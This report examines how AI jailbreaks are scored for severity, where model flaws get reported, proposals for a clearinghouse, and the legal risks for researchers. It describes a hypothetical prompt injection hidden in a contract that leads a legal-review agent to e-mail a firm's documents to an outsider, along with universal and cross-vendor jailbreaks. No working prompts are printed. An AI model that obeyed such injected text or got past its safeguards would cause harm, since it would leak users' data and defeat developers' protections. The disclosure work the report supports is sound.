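One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a free logging component that a huge number of Java programs use. It became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model just before then and got it to find Log4Shell, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been very large. If the jailbreak worked for nothing else, it would have scored zero on breadth, but the assessor could still have raised the level because that one answer put so many systems at risk. If someone got the same answer from the same model today, the capability gain would be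 zero because every scanner already detects Log4Shell, and the assessment would stop at CJS-0.

Unlike CJS, the CVSS base score describes what an attacker can do to a system that has the vulnerability, so Log4Shell still has the maximum score of 10.0 it received in 2021. A hospital that never updated its software is in at least as much danger now as it was then. CJS measures how much a model helps the attacker, so a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell can score zero.

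The Amazon jailbreak would presumably also be CJS-0, if Anthropic's tests of other models were right. Anthropic's main defence in June was that attackers could get the same help elsewhere, and under the draft it wrote afterwards, that argument alone is enough to end an assessment.

### Publishing raises the score

A difficult jailbreak scores zero on discoverability when a researcher reports it in confidence, but it gets the maximum score once the researcher publishes it, even though the model hasn't changed.

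Anthropic wants the score to guide how quickly a developer responds, so it makes sense to count publication. A jailbreak that thousands of people can copy from a website is more urgent than one known to a single researcher. The draft also accounts for rediscovery by treating a technique as public if it is easy enough to find. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, a proposal from the think tank CNAS, includes a similar measure called diffusion, so the idea isn't limited to vendors.

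But the rule rewards the wrong behaviour if developers use the score to decide what to fix first. Keeping a jailbreak private lowers its score and may delay the fix, so a researcher whom the developer ignores can raise its priority by publishing it. The developer could also blame the severity on the publication rather than on its own weak safeguard.

One way around this would be to publish two scores, one for what the jailbreak unlocks and another for how likely attackers are to use it. Disclosing the jailbreak would then raise only the second score. CVSS similarly keeps the existence of exploit code out of its base score and treats it as an optional adjustment.

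Publication can also lower a CJS rating. If a jailbroken model finds a new vulnerability and someone publishes it, scanners can soon detect it, and the jailbreak no longer gives an attacker much advantage.

### The baseline depends on other companies' models

It makes more sense to judge a jailbreak's severity by what existing tools can already do than to judge an ordinary software flaw that way. A hospital's server is no safer because another hospital's server has the same vulnerability. But an attacker who wants help writing an exploit can use any model that provides it, so blocking one model achieves little if five others provide the same help. Blocking it may even do harm, because defenders lose that help too. Anthropic therefore tries to block Fable only from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find.

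CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) likewise gives a low rating to jailbreaks that unlock only what is already available.

Under this approach, one developer's carelessness lowers the score of a jailbreak in another developer's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. If attackers can rely on those two models, a jailbreak of either of the others may gain them less and so score lower. Each developer can point to the others, and none has much reason to strengthen its safeguards first.

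The scores also go out of date. A jailbreak Anthropic rates as critical in July could be CJS-0 by December because a rival has released a better model, even if Anthropic never fixed it. A CJS rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a low score means the safeguards held or attackers have plenty of alternatives.

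A scale can avoid the moving baseline by not comparing a jailbreak with other tools. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the AI bug bounty 0DIN, scores a jailbreak from 0 to 10 according to how many vendors and models it affects, how many forbidden subjects it works for and how good the answers are. The score is a weighted average of these four measures, multiplied by ten. Vendors count for 25 per cent, models for 15 per cent, and subjects and quality for 30 per cent each. In the paper's worked example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, and works for two of three subjects with answers of 80 per cent quality, scores 6.95.

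0DIN's score doesn't fall merely because a rival's model improves, but a jailbreak can score high for producing material that anyone could find with a search engine. Anthropic's question is more useful to a government deciding whether to shut down a model. 0DIN's formula is better for comparing jailbreak techniques, because the score doesn't depend on what else attackers have.

Neither scale measures what a jailbroken model is connected to. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique is far more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot. CNAS comes closer to measuring this, with an axis for whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task by an agent. A jailbreak's rating on that axis can change quickly. CNAS notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak of Fable for single exchanges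 within hours and extended it to agents within days.

### Vendors grading their own models

Anthropic's draft leaves most of the judgment to whoever scores the jailbreak, and the developer will usually score it first. A developer can avoid an expensive fix, bad publicity or another shutdown by giving the jailbreak a low severity rating. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will have a credibility problem.

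The rule against lowering a calculated level gives limited protection, because the developer also chooses the numbers that go into the calculation. The choice on the first axis matters most, because the developer can stop the assessment if it decides that a jailbreak offers nothing more than existing tools, but has to continue if it decides that the jailbreak offers slightly more. It may be hard to decide between the two, especially if nobody has tested what rival models can do on the same task.

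Letting the developer assess a jailbreak's severity first has practical advantages. The developer can compare the jailbroken model with a version that has no safeguards, and search its records to see whether anyone else has used the technique, without showing the jailbreak to more people. Software vendors have long scored their own vulnerabilities, sometimes harshly, as Google did when it gave a Gemini CLI vulnerability the maximum CVSS score.

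A CVSS score is easier to check than a CJS score, though. An administrator can often install the affected version and see what an attacker could do. To check a CJS score, an outsider needs the jailbreak, permission to use it and enough expertise to judge whether the answers would help an expert. Public tests can supply some of the comparison. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), for example, describes how FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four leading models under identical conditions. But a general test like this doesn't grade a particular report.

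The government was not a neutral judge in June either, given its quarrels with Anthropic. CNAS wants a permanent process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce the attacks and rate their severity. CAISI's tests of Fable's safeguards were a small step toward this, but the public knows the result mainly from Anthropic.

### The HackerOne programme and the industry's version

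When Fable returned, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of the model on the bug bounty platform HackerOne. The programme filled a gap left by the company's other bug bounties. Anthropic limits its ordinary bug bounty to its infrastructure and code, and it told people who found jailbreaks to send an e-mail. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* focused on universal jailbreaks, so a narrow one like Amazon's did not fit that programme's main aim. The new programme doesn't require a jailbreak to be universal.

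Anthropic also promised to set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, it will start deploying temporary defences as soon as it confirms the severity. It will also notify the government of significant jailbreaks, so a report to Anthropic may reach officials even if the researcher never contacts them, but it should come with an assessment.

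In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Tom's Hardware calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. The framework has almost the same four axes, each scored from 0 to 3, and the same moving baseline. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it makes a model about as capable of cyberattacks as the model would be without safeguards.

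The Forum groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and discovery under likelihood. A developer could report severity and likelihood separately, but the framework adds them into one final rating, so publishing a jailbreak can still raise its rating. The Forum also says that developers should handle a jailbreak rated zero through their usual policies and ordinary security ratings, since a zero doesn't mean the jailbreak is harmless.

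According to Kumari, in *Explained*, the Forum advises against relying on the framework for now and is taking comments until 21 December 2026, while it tests the scale on different jailbreaks. Adopting the framework would not oblige a developer to accept reports. Google belongs to the Forum but excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme, so a researcher could rate a jailbreak of Gemini as critical on the shared scale and still have no suitable place to report it.

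## Where should a flaw in a deployed model be reported?

A researcher who finds a flaw in a language model often can't tell where to report it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *FLARE-AI* that developers often have two or three e-mail addresses for different kinds of report, and that even experienced AI researchers struggle to choose between them. Choosing where to report is harder still when a flaw affects several developers. Researchers repeatedly asked the team where to send such flaws, and the answer was often several places, each with its own form and rules.

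### One flaw, four companies

Suppose a researcher tests an agent that reviews contracts for law firms. Each firm can choose which of three developers' models the agent runs on. The researcher opens a trial account, hides an instruction in a test contract and finds that the agent e-mails the account's other documents to an outside address. This happens with all three models, and the same contract also hijacks the agents that the developers themselves sell.

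The researcher should tell the maker of the contract agent first, because its customers' documents are at risk and it can protect them fastest. It can stop the agent from e-mailing any address the firm hasn't approved, whichever model is running. The researcher should tell the three model developers on the same day. Each may need weeks to retrain a model or adjust a filter, and if one changes its model early, an attacker who notices could try the same attack on the other two. Telling all four companies also makes it harder for the agent's maker and the developers to leave the problem to one another.

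CERT/CC should get the report that day too. Other products probably use the same models, and an outsider has no list of those products. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, points out that people who report a flaw in one system aren't "looking across all the vendors and third-party integrators" that might share it. Reporting the flaw to public databases of AI failures can wait until the embargo ends.

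All five recipients need much the same facts:

| What to include | In this case | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact version of each model, and any special mode that was on | One model name can cover several versions and modes |
| Access route | The contract agent, and each developer's own agent | A fault that appears only in the contract agent is probably its maker's to fix |
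| Success rate | 14 of 20 attempts on the first model, 11 on the second, 6 on the third | The same input can work once and then fail |
| Evidence | The test contract, the times, the session identifiers and the e-mail the agent sent | Developers can find the sessions in their own logs |
| Consequence | A stranger receives private documents when a user asks for a review | Staff can judge how urgent the flaw is |
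| Other recipients | The other companies and CERT/CC | The companies can agree on a date |
| Publication plans | A conference talk after 90 days, without the wording of the instruction | The companies know how long they have |

Whether a developer accepts the report can depend on the success rate. Under OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, a prompt injection against one of the company's agents must work at least half the time. If all three developers had this rule, the third could turn the report down, and the second might too. Even if the true rate for the second developer's model is 55 per cent, a repeat of the 20 attempts would produce fewer than ten successes about one time in four. With 200 attempts, the result would fall below half only about one time in fifteen, so the researcher should run more tests on that model before writing the report.

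A threshold like this keeps staff from investigating flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attacker who sent the contract to a thousand firms that use the third model could still expect to succeed about 300 times.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems run by AI developers, cybersecurity bodies and organisations that collect reports of AI failures. One, an OECD framework that some governments use among themselves, doesn't accept submissions from the public. The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including 14 academics, nine employees of AI developers and three people from bug bounty platforms.

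The table gives their findings for eight of the systems. CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI.

| System | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Route to publication | Process for sharing reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI bug bounty) | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
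| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | No | Yes |
| 0DIN | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three developers in the contract case were Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the researcher would fill in 17 or 18 required fields for them and another 13 for CERT/CC. Much of this would be the same information in a different order, and the researcher would still have to work out how to reach the maker of the contract agent.

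Of the 12 systems, only three allow anonymous reports. Nine offer a route to publication, and eight have some stated process for sharing reports with other organisations. However, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who reports a flaw to one developer therefore can't assume that the others will hear about it.

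The forms also leave out details that recipients want. Most have a field only for the model's name, or leave the version and access route to a free-text box. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the researcher has published the flaw or is about to, although the people who handle reports called this critical for prioritizing them. Only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, although a researcher who finds that an image generator produces it may commit a crime merely by keeping or sending the evidence.

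Researchers told the team that long report forms would put them off, while recipients of the reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw. A company can ask follow-up questions to fill the gaps in a short report, unless the report is anonymous and leaves no way to reply.

The people who made this comparison also built a tool to solve the problems they describe. Their field counts are easy to check against the forms, though some forms will have changed since mid-2025, when the team looked at most of them. Their belief that the confusion discourages reporting is harder to check, because it rests on what researchers told them and nobody can count the reports that people gave up on.

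### One form for several recipients

The tool, also called FLARE-AI (short for Flaw Reporting for AI), is a free, open-source website released in July 2026. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the site stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the site uses the first two answers to sort the report into one of four types. The contract flaw has harmed nobody yet but would be useful to a thief, so it would count as a vulnerability.

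The site then shows only the questions that fit that type. Six fields are compulsory, and the researcher can fill in up to 30. The site produces a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The researcher can download the file and send it personally, or let the site send it. The site suggests recipients based on the models and the type of flaw reported, drawing on a list of dozens of developers, government agencies, databases and coordinators, and the researcher decides which of them get the report. Some recipients have a direct connection to the site, and the rest receive the report at their official e-mail address.

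CERT/CC receives these reports in VINCE, the platform it already uses for software vulnerabilities. Its staff review them with Carnegie Mellon's AI Security Incident Response Team, contact the affected companies when a report warrants it, and can issue CVEs. The university saw an urgent need for the AI team in the summer of 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*.

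Many of these ideas come from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper by Longpre and others. It grew out of a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI, whose participants wanted standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share researchers' findings. The earlier paper had a different plan for delivering reports. Companies and agencies would subscribe to tags, and a coordination centre would send them every report with any of their tags. Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency to "Impacts: Cybersecurity". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends this plan to organisations that test AI.

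With subscriptions, the maker of the contract agent could sign up for reports on the three models it uses and learn of flaws from researchers who had never heard of the company. Under FLARE-AI, a small company like this may not be on the list of recipients, and the researcher or CERT/CC would then have to find it. But subscriptions give the researcher less control over who learns of an unfixed flaw, and the centre would need to check that subscribers are who they claim to be.

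Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI gets more flaws reported or fixed, and Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research. Their evidence so far comes from sessions in which security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. Some terms confused the participants, and they wanted an "unknown" option for details they couldn't supply, so the team clarified the terms and added the option. The sessions couldn't test what recipients would do with the reports.

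Easier reporting may also create more work for the people who read the reports. Some of the security researchers warned that near-identical reports, each with a slightly different prompt, could flood the system. Participants at DEF CON similarly mass-produced jailbreaks for $50 each in 2024. The security researchers suggested software that recognises reports with the same meaning, since a check for identical text would miss most of them. Large developers could also benefit more than small ones, which may lack the staff to connect their systems to the site.

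### When nobody answers

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper e-mailed a report of a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI. The report had screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

This is one researcher's experience with one company, and an outsider can't tell whether anyone read the report or quietly fixed the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may play a part, because a written record that a company knew of a danger could help prove negligence. That is possible, but having too few people to read the inbox would look the same from outside. Either way, FLARE-AI would not have helped if it had delivered the same report to the same address.

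Good contacts only partly solve the problem. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, finds that the developers it works with listen, but dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

Two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), have advised developers on running a reporting channel for jailbreaks, which they call safeguard bypasses. Their joint post, which appears on AISI's website as *From bugs to bypasses*, examines how far methods from software security carry over. They based their principles partly on AISI's work testing developers' safeguards and judging a public contest to attack AI agents, according to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*.

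Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main principles. A developer should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. Before inviting outsiders, it should look for weaknesses itself and deal with those it finds. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique identifier and providing tools to copy and share it. In the contract case, an identifier for each test session would save the developers from searching their logs by date and time.

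The NCSC and AISI also say that a developer should have mature security management and disclosure processes before it opens such a programme. Without them, it may mishandle the reports, which take a lot of work to sort through. This condition makes sense for a bounty that invites hundreds of strangers to attack a model. But a company with poor processes could use it as an excuse to offer no reporting channel, even though researchers will still find jailbreaks in its models. Such a company could at least assign someone to read the reports and confirm receipt.

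The two bodies left open what rewards participants need, how public the programmes should be and how to judge a bypass without knowing where customers use the model. They also left open how developers could work together on attacks that carry over from one model to another, which is the difficulty in the contract case.

### Two jailbreaks that worked almost everywhere

CERT/CC has already handled a case like this. In early 2025, David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle each reported a jailbreak that worked on many chatbots with almost the same wording. CERT/CC covered both in one public notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), which listed products from eight companies as affected by the first jailbreak and from seven as affected by the second. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak minor on its own but thought the number of affected systems increased the risk.

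CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March, which gave them 50 days to respond before it published its notice on 25 April. It notified Meta on 18 March and X, whose sister company xAI made the chatbot Grok, on 8 April, which gave them 38 and 17 days. The notice also lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but gives no notification date for Microsoft. Such gaps are a reason for the researcher in the contract case to list every affected model and product in the first report.

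Only DeepSeek's reply appears in the notice. DeepSeek called the problem a "traditional jailbreak attack", not a vulnerability in its system's design. The notice lists the company's status for the first jailbreak as "not affected", but also lists its chatbot among those the jailbreak worked on. For the other six companies, CERT/CC recorded that it had received no statement, though elsewhere in the notice it wrote that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services to stop the jailbreaks. Some may have replied privately, but a user of one of these chatbots couldn't tell from the notice whether its maker had fixed anything.

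The case shows the limits of a coordinator's power. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* quotes the organization's charter, which makes it a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities. CERT/CC knows whom to contact, but it can't make a company answer, acknowledge a problem or fix it. It can publish without the company's consent, so the two reports came out even though six vendors did not respond.

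### Proposals for a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation that does for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software, and more. This clearinghouse would accept reports all year round from people whose identity it had checked. It would grade each jailbreak on a standard scale, using outside specialists to judge, for example, whether a model's chemistry advice would work. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish and pay them a bounty funded by the developers. It would also release statistics on the number and severity of the jailbreaks it had received and how long each developer took to fix them.

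The grading and the statistics would change the most. A developer that ignored a report, as xAI appears to have done, would show up in the figures as slow to fix its models. Developers also wouldn't be the only ones deciding how severe a flaw is. But they would pay the bounties and help write the severity scale, so the clearinghouse would depend on the companies it judged. If a developer refused to take part, the clearinghouse could do little more than CERT/CC did in 2025.

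An organisation that collects instructions for weapons has good reason to check who is sending and requesting them. But the same identity check might deter someone who found a serious flaw while breaking a developer's terms of use, and such people most need the anonymity that FLARE-AI offers.

Developers can also share reports with each other. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave urge them to use it heavily and to publish how much they do. If the three developers in the contract case were members, the first to receive the report could warn the other two. A developer gains nothing immediately by warning a rival, but it may do so in the hope of being warned next time. Researchers outside the Forum can't submit reports through the agreement, and the maker of the contract agent would learn of the flaw only if one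 of the developers chose to tell it.

A US executive order of 2 June 2026, ten days before the Fable shutdown, also called for a clearinghouse, devoted to AI cybersecurity. Carnegie Mellon University describes this as part of a federal effort to coordinate how people find, validate and fix AI vulnerabilities, and says that CERT/CC and FLARE-AI are well placed to contribute. A cybersecurity clearinghouse should be a suitable place to report an agent that leaks legal documents, but it may be a worse fit for Barton-Cooper's report about chemical weapons, which would need reviewers with quite different expertise.

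### Would a clearinghouse be a target?

The most serious objection to collecting flaws in one place is that somebody might steal them. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and it may be greater for jailbreaks than for ordinary software vulnerabilities. Someone who steals a description of a software vulnerability often still has to write an exploit, and the vulnerability becomes much less useful once users install the fix. Someone who steals a jailbreak may only need to copy and paste it, and may be able to get past a fix by rewording it.

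FLARE-AI largely avoids having such a collection because it doesn't store reports by default, but the recipients do. In the contract case, four companies and CERT/CC would each have a copy, and a thief would need to break into only one of them. Sending the reports separately, as researchers do now, creates just as many copies. A clearinghouse that stores reports adds a single place where a thief could find flaws in every developer's models.

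CERT/CC's long history of handling unfixed software vulnerabilities suggests that the risk is manageable, though a clearinghouse like the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would hold more dangerous material. They want it to host shared collections of jailbreaks that developers could use to train their classifiers, and those collections would have to stay available long after the original reports were closed. The proposal to notify governments at the same time as developers would create more copies, possibly including some at agencies that use unfixed vulnerabilities themselves. After the Fable affair, developers may also worry that officials will act on a report before they have had time to assess it.

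These are better arguments for limiting what a clearinghouse keeps than for not having one. To coordinate a fix for the contract flaw, the clearinghouse needs to know which products are affected, how serious the flaw is and whom to contact. It could delete the hidden instruction once its specialists had graded the flaw and all four companies had confirmed they had a copy. The training collections could stay with the developers, which already hold similar material. But retraining sometimes brings an old flaw back, and without the original instruction the clearinghouse would have to rely on the researcher or the companies to test for it again.

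## What legal and contractual risks do researchers take?

A researcher who reports a flaw in a language model also tells the vendor how they found it, and their testing may have broken the vendor's rules or even the law. Vendors have closed the accounts of people who tested their models. Researchers have so far mostly feared lawsuits and prosecutions rather than faced them, but that fear may stop some from reporting flaws.

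### Losing the account

Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that merely probing a model for harmful output violates developers' usage policies. The developer can then close the account without going to court. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes how Midjourney twice banned Reid Southen after he reported early results from his investigation into whether its image generator plagiarised existing pictures. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, but Midjourney banned those as well and kept the subscription fees.

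In the other case, a team comparing jailbreaks left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. The team tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and reported no suspensions there.

Researchers can avoid bans by testing models they download and run on their own computers. Much independent testing has concentrated on Meta's open models for this reason, so closed models get less outside scrutiny.

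### Computer-misuse laws

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without permission. A researcher can look for flaws in Windows on their own machine, but a hosted language model runs on the vendor's machines, so every test raises the question of whether the vendor permitted it.

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice (2022) told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care not to harm anyone, and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of product safer. Under the same policy, prosecutors decline most cases in which someone only went beyond what a contract allowed, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly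 Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022).

The researcher who tested the contract agent would face little risk of federal prosecution because they used a trial account and a test document. Amiet's work on CodeRabbit was riskier because he ran code on the company's servers and obtained its passwords.

The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a vendor can still sue and a state can still bring charges under its own law. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported in early May that the policy was still in effect and that attempts to change the law itself had made no progress.

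The policy also covers only security research. Researchers test whether models discriminate, invent facts or produce fake intimate images too, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that existing protections may not extend to such work. Someone who shows that a hiring chatbot rejects older applicants may therefore have weaker protection than someone who makes it leak applicants' CVs.

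When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's own research into its model amounted to hacking, and asked the court to dismiss the suit partly on that ground. OpenAI made this argument in its defence and was not suing the newspaper for its tests.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for security research. The government announced one in May 2026 as part of a National Security Bill. According to a *Policy Pulse* issue from the end of that month, the draft covered only British nationals with chartered accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, about 300 people in a workforce of 69,600. Even they could only scan for known vulnerabilities. They could not confirm that a vulnerability was real, take part in a bug bounty or use an AI agent.

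A defence this narrow would hardly help people who test language models. A researcher can't find a new prompt injection by scanning for known vulnerabilities, and has to try it to learn whether it works. British campaigners say the UK is falling behind the United States and other countries that already protect researchers, but American researchers are relying on a policy that a later administration could withdraw.

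### Is a jailbreak a broken lock?

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions, and security research already has one. For the 2024 round, researchers asked for another to cover AI "trustworthiness" research, which includes tests for bias and harmful output. The Justice Department called for legal protection for AI research, and NTIA, the government's telecommunications agency, also supported the idea.

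The Copyright Office recommended refusing the exemption, mainly because it concluded that section 1201 did not apply to the techniques researchers had described. That conclusion was good news for researchers. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed the Office's advice in October 2024.

Someone who opens a new account after a ban still logs in with a valid password. Most courts that have considered the question don't count this as circumvention, even if it breaks the terms of use, but hacking the login system would be different. Slowing down or switching internet addresses to avoid a limit on how fast someone can send prompts isn't circumvention either.

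When it considered jailbreaks, the Office reasoned that a lock requires a key, such as a password, before it lets anyone in, while a chatbot's safeguards require nothing like that because an almost endless variety of ordinary prompts get through. The system also appears to process a jailbreak the same way as any other prompt. The Office also doubted whether users of a hosted chatbot ever get access to the copyrighted model behind it.

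The petitioners had argued that fear of section 1201 discouraged research, but the Office found no concrete example of anyone abandoning work because of it. The Office attributed the difficulties to vendors' control over their own services, and an exemption would not have restored Southen's accounts.

The decision gives researchers a good argument against a threat under section 1201, but not immunity. The Office said it was not approving the conduct, and it considered only hosted services. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose Hacking Policy Council had asked for the clarification, thinks breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal.

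A new round began in June 2026. On 28 October the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). That would keep the exemption for security research in force until October 2030. The Office has grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes and is taking comments on them from December 2026 to March 2027. It refused an exemption for AI trustworthiness research in 2024, although the late-May issue of *Policy Pulse* lists that exemption as already in force.

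### Evidence that is illegal to keep

Researchers normally save a model's output as evidence. If the output is a sexual image of a child, saving or sending it may be a crime, whatever the purpose. Child-safety experts warned Longpre and colleagues that a reporting system could accidentally distribute such material, which is why FLARE-AI doesn't accept it.

Unlike the other risks, this one remains even with the vendor's permission. The Justice Department's policy doesn't help either, because it covers access to computers, not possession of images.

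### What a safe harbour can promise

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and others proposed that AI developers make two promises to researchers who act in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure rules. The legal promise is not to sue them, and the technical promise is to protect their accounts. To keep the technical promise, a developer could let an independent body, such as a university, decide which researchers get protected access, or at least explain each suspension and offer a proper appeal. The paper argues that researchers need both promises because a developer that has agreed not to sue can still close their accounts.

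Developers have been more willing to promise legal protection. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67 per cent of the disclosure policies that mention AI, compared with 18 per cent of those that don't. In total, about 54 of the 264 vendors they studied had such a clause.

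A policy's safe harbour clause may still not cover a researcher's work. Many policies exclude jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that the safe harbour may then not clearly apply to people who test them. Some developers also reserve the right to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. The technical promise has made less progress, and in August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described researchers as breaking usage policies without clear protection.

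In January 2026 the bug bounty platform HackerOne published a standard text for its customers, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The company also waives terms of use that would interfere with the research, and promises to support the researcher if someone else makes a claim over authorised research. The text covers only systems that the company owns or controls. Even if the maker of the contract agent adopted it, the three developers whose models the agent uses could still close the researcher's accounts.

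No company can make promises on behalf of other people. The table shows which protections help a researcher who has followed the rules.

| Threat | Justice Department policy | Vendor's promise not to sue | Vendor's promise to protect accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor closes the account | No | No | Yes |
| The vendor sues | No | Yes | No |
| A customer or another company sues | No | No | No |
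| Federal prosecutors bring a hacking charge | Usually | Helps to show permission | No |
| State or foreign prosecutors bring a hacking charge | No | Helps to show permission | No |
| Police find illegal images | No | No | No |

A company can also withdraw the legal protections it has promised researchers. *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026) describes a 2020 dispute between MIT researchers and Voatz, whose voting app had been used in several US elections. The researchers found flaws, which Voatz denied. Voatz then removed its legal protections for independent researchers and, according to some of those involved, reported one researcher to the FBI. HackerOne responded by dropping Voatz from its platform, but this did not help the researcher.

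### Secrecy as the price of a bounty

Researchers must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) to take part in OpenAI's or Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks involving biological and other weapons. OpenAI's terms state that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without its express consent. Cisco had to sue in 2005 to stop Michael Lynn from discussing its routers, whereas researchers who sign an NDA agree to confidentiality before they start work.

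There are good reasons to keep weapons jailbreaks strictly secret. They are easy to copy and reword, and they can produce answers, such as instructions for growing a pathogen, that remain dangerous after the model is fixed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that premature publication could cause serious harm, but argue that these agreements mostly protect the developers' reputations. The agreements have no end date and don't clearly allow researchers to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Researchers also can't tell governments without permission. The public therefore can't find out how often the safeguards fail or how quickly developers repair them.

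Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think the terms drive people away. A researcher who won't sign has no safe way to report a biological-weapons jailbreak directly to these developers, and many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead. They cite critical Hacker News comments about OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 as evidence that capable testers are staying out. One commenter was interested in the work but thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". A few comments can't show how many people stayed out, and the developers haven't published enough about their applicants for outsiders to tell.

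The two propose a narrower agreement. Researchers would still have to keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but they could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a reasonable period had passed. They could also tell government bodies and other affected developers about the problem. Anthropic already allows much of this in its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

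The narrower terms would keep the most dangerous material secret, though the developer and the researcher might disagree about how general a description has to be. A single sentence about the method could be enough for a skilled attacker. But that risk doesn't justify stopping a researcher from saying that they reported a universal jailbreak in March and that the developer fixed it in June. Those facts give an attacker almost no help, and they let the public see how long the fix took.

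### Microsoft and Nightmare Eclipse

In the spring of 2026, a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published six unpatched Windows vulnerabilities, with exploits, over about six weeks. The vulnerabilities affected components such as Microsoft's antivirus program and disk encryption. The US cybersecurity agency CISA soon listed three of them as exploited by attackers.

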